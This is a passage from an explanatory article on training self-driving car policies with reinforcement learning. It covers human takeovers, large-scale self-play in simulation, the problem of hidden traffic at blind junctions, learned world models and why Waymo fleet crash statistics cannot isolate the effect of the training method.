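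Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps per second, or 2.8 hours, although the paper reports about two. Takeovers were frequent for the first 10,000 steps and then became rarer, but they rose again at around 50,000 steps, when the vehicle met more pedestrians, cyclists and cars. By 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete the route without help, and it later got through a busy intersection on a route it had not trained on. The paper describes individual test drives but gives no collision rate, so the vehicle's reliability is hard to judge.

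Li and colleagues counted crashes in a simulator. They trained H-DSAC while a human watched a screen and could take over with a gaming wheel, and it crashed 32 times in 50,000 steps. A similar agent without human help crashed about 7,440 times in a million steps, a rate about 12 times higher. The human controlled the car for about 30% of H-DSAC's training steps. A person who drove for all 50,000 steps crashed 23 times.

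The real vehicle sensed its surroundings as 240 distances to nearby vehicles and obstacles. A measurement that ends at a parked van gives no information about a car behind it, so any caution about hidden traffic had to come from the human's takeovers.

Constant supervision is also tiring. *UniIntervene++* (2026), which covers robot learning in general, observes that most such methods rely on the operator to monitor the robot and decide when to take over. It gives these tasks to a second learning agent and keeps the human as a backup. At a blind junction, however, the second agent would have no better view than the first.

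Other methods account for poor takeovers. RLIF, which *UniIntervene++* reviews, penalises the agent when a takeover begins but does not assume that the human's correction was close to optimal. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) trains a driving system on takeover data that the paper describes as imperfect.

### Self-play over 1.6 billion kilometres

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), a team at Apple, did all their training in simulation, so every crash was simulated. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* describes their simulator, Gigaflow, in which up to 150 road users share a map. One neural network controls all of them, including the lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. Each road user has its own goals and its own reward weights for things such as avoiding collisions and stopping at red lights, so some drive cautiously while others run red lights. Because the network learns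 through self-play, the traffic improves as the network does.

A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The team reports a cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, which works out to under $8,000 for the run.

Training over 1.6 billion kilometres would be unacceptable on real roads. Drivers in the United States have about one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. At that rate, they would have about 1,900 crashes over the training distance, and a beginner would have far more.

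Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the finished policy on three driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. The last two use recordings of real traffic. The policy beat the best earlier result on each benchmark, although the competing policies had been designed or trained for that benchmark. Its training maps were altered versions of CARLA's, which may have improved its result on CARLA.

The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The team reviewed every collision and judged that only five, all in Waymax, were avoidable and the policy's fault. Many of the others happened because a scenario began with two road users overlapping, or because a simulated car swerved into the ego vehicle.

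In CARLA, a fifth of the policy's infractions involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and did not react to the car. The team treats these as a limitation of the benchmark and argues that preventing them would require tailoring the policy to such scenarios. But real people also run out from behind other vehicles, as the girl in Santa Monica did.

In a longer test inside Gigaflow, the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. For this test the team reduced the random disturbances and set every road user to put safety first. Comparing the result with the human figure of 829,000 kilometres would be misleading, because the simulated traffic consisted of careful copies of the same policy. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that no one can make claims about real roads until such a policy has been transferred out of simulation.

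### What the simulated drivers can see

Each Gigaflow agent receives the position, direction, speed and size of the 20 nearest road users within 200 metres, but not their goals or driving styles. The simulator does not explicitly model occlusion, but the team argues that the limit of 20 prepares the agent for incomplete information.

This limit removes the most distant road users, whereas a parked van can hide one of the nearest. At the blind T-junction, a car ten metres behind the van would normally be among the 20, so the agent would know whether the road was clear and would have no reason to learn to creep. The policy performed well on the recorded benchmarks, which contain some occlusion, but their overall scores do not show how it handled blind junctions.

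Sisask and colleagues, who hope to use a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu, also trained their agents with perfect observations. They conclude that the simulation must include occlusion and detection errors before such a policy can work in practice.

Their agents also relied on cooperation from other drivers. In 63 test scenarios, one car approached on a main road and another from a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the scenarios the car on the main road let the other go first. Hiding the line from the agents changed who gave way in only one scenario. A car that learned this behaviour might pull out in front of a human driver who expected to have priority.

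*SPACeR* (2025) names this kind of divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Recordings of human drivers can help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), agents trained on 100 maps caused a collision in 28.9% of tests with rule-based traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced this rate to 16.8%, although adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8%. Training on 10,000 maps without any human data reduced the rate more, to 3.2%.

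Simulators can also include occlusion, as Yin and colleagues' simulator does in its camera views. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains agents on rendered images, and argues that these need not look realistic as long as they contain the information needed for planning. Deciding how much traffic to hide is harder.

### A simulator with too few hidden cars

At the blind T-junction, crossing blind was worth $1-11p$ and creeping was worth $0.95-0.1p$, where $p$ is the chance of a hidden car. Suppose the simulator has a hidden car on 0.1% of approaches, but the real road has one on 2%.

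| Plan | Value in the simulator | Value on the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross blind | 0.989 | 0.780 |
| Creep, then decide | 0.950 | 0.948 |

The agent learns to cross blind, which is the right choice in the simulator. On the road, it crashes on one approach in 50, like the POMDP planner given too low a rate. Longer training in the same simulator would not correct the mistake, because crossing blind is still the right choice there.

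Testing may not reveal the mistake either. In the simulator, the agent has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 approaches without a crash. On the road, it has a 67% chance of completing 20 without one, so a short trial like Honda's check of a simulated policy on a real car could easily miss the problem.

Overestimating how often cars are hidden does less harm than underestimating it. An agent trained with hidden cars on 2% of approaches would creep on a road where the true figure was 0.1%, and would lose about 0.04 per approach, compared with about 0.17 for the agent that wrongly crosses blind. Designers who do not know the true rate therefore have reason to hide too many cars rather than too few.

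A higher crash penalty also helps if the simulator has some hidden cars. With a penalty of 1,000 instead of 10, the agent would creep even if the chance of a hidden car were only 0.1%. But in a simulator without occlusion, that chance is zero, so no penalty can make creeping worthwhile.

The behaviour of the hidden drivers matters as much as their number. Suppose a simulated car is hidden on 2% of approaches, which is the correct rate, but 19 out of 20 simulated drivers brake in time. Only 0.1% of blind crossings then end in a crash, and the agent again learns to cross blind. On a road where drivers are speeding or distracted, fewer would brake in time.

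### Reconstructed streets and learned world models

Developers can base a simulator on recordings instead of inventing the traffic. One approach reconstructs a recorded street in three dimensions, so an agent can drive through it and receive camera images from new positions. RAD, a method that *Improving While Deployed* cites, uses reinforcement learning in scenes built by 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as many soft, coloured blobs fitted to the original images.

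A reconstruction has no data for places that the recording car never saw. When the simulated car creeps past the van, the simulator has to generate the stretch of road behind it. If the simulator leaves that stretch empty, the agent learns that looking there has no benefit. If a designer adds traffic, the agent learns to expect traffic at whatever rate the designer chose. The recording car may have seen that stretch later, as it drove past the van, but by then different cars could have been there.

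A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe after each action, so the agent can practise on predictions instead of driving. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe a common design in *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving*. An encoder compresses each camera image into a short code, and a recurrent network predicts the next code from the earlier ones. Other networks turn the codes into images and rewards. Training adjusts all these networks to maximise the probability of the recorded sequence.

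Such models can be effective for training. Think2Drive, which Li, Pan and colleagues review, trained its planner inside a learned model and was the first system to solve every scenario in a demanding set of CARLA tests. GAIA-1 learned from driving recorded in British cities and can generate new scenes.

The training objective rewards a model only for predicting what the sensors recorded. A car that stays behind a van throughout a recording changes none of the images, so predicting it doesn't improve the model's score. The model can learn how often cars emerge from behind obstacles, because the recordings show that. But careful drivers rarely pull out when their view is blocked, so the recordings contain few examples of what happens when someone does.

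It is unclear whether current world models generate traffic at a realistic rate and speed in areas the vehicle cannot see. Li, Pan and colleagues tested their world model in simulation and changed the ego vehicle's dynamics, but not the hidden traffic. A direct test would compare the generated traffic with a record of the real traffic, perhaps from a drone like the one that filmed the Aachen junctions.

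### Why fleet figures do not settle the question

Waymo's latest analysis covers more than 270 million miles that its driverless taxis drove on real roads in five US metropolitan areas through June 2026. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 841 fewer crashes. The taxis also had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

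Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had, or 390 fewer. This implies about 16 crashes instead of just over 400.

Waymo calculates the human rate from police reports and mileage in the same areas, then applies a 32% correction for unreported injury crashes. Without the correction, the reduction would still be roughly three quarters. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the comparison excludes motorways and cannot adjust for every difference, such as the time of day. The taxis also often drive empty between trips, so no passengers can be injured on those drives.

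An independent study of an earlier, smaller data set also found fewer crashes. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, a research institute that US insurers fund. Clubic adds that the study covered 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and that the cars' crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

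These figures cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because they compare a complete system with ordinary drivers. The system includes expensive sensors, fast automatic braking and a limited service area. Some of the human drivers are tired or distracted, and some drive old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the criticism that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. To measure the effect of reinforcement learning, a company would have to run two versions of the same car on the same streets that differ only in their training method.

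The fleet figures also don't cover crashes during training, and an average over so many miles can hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. Suppose the fleet came to a blind junction once every million miles and always crossed without looking. If there were a hidden car on 2% of approaches, this would add only about five crashes to the roughly 190 injury crashes that Waymo's figures imply.
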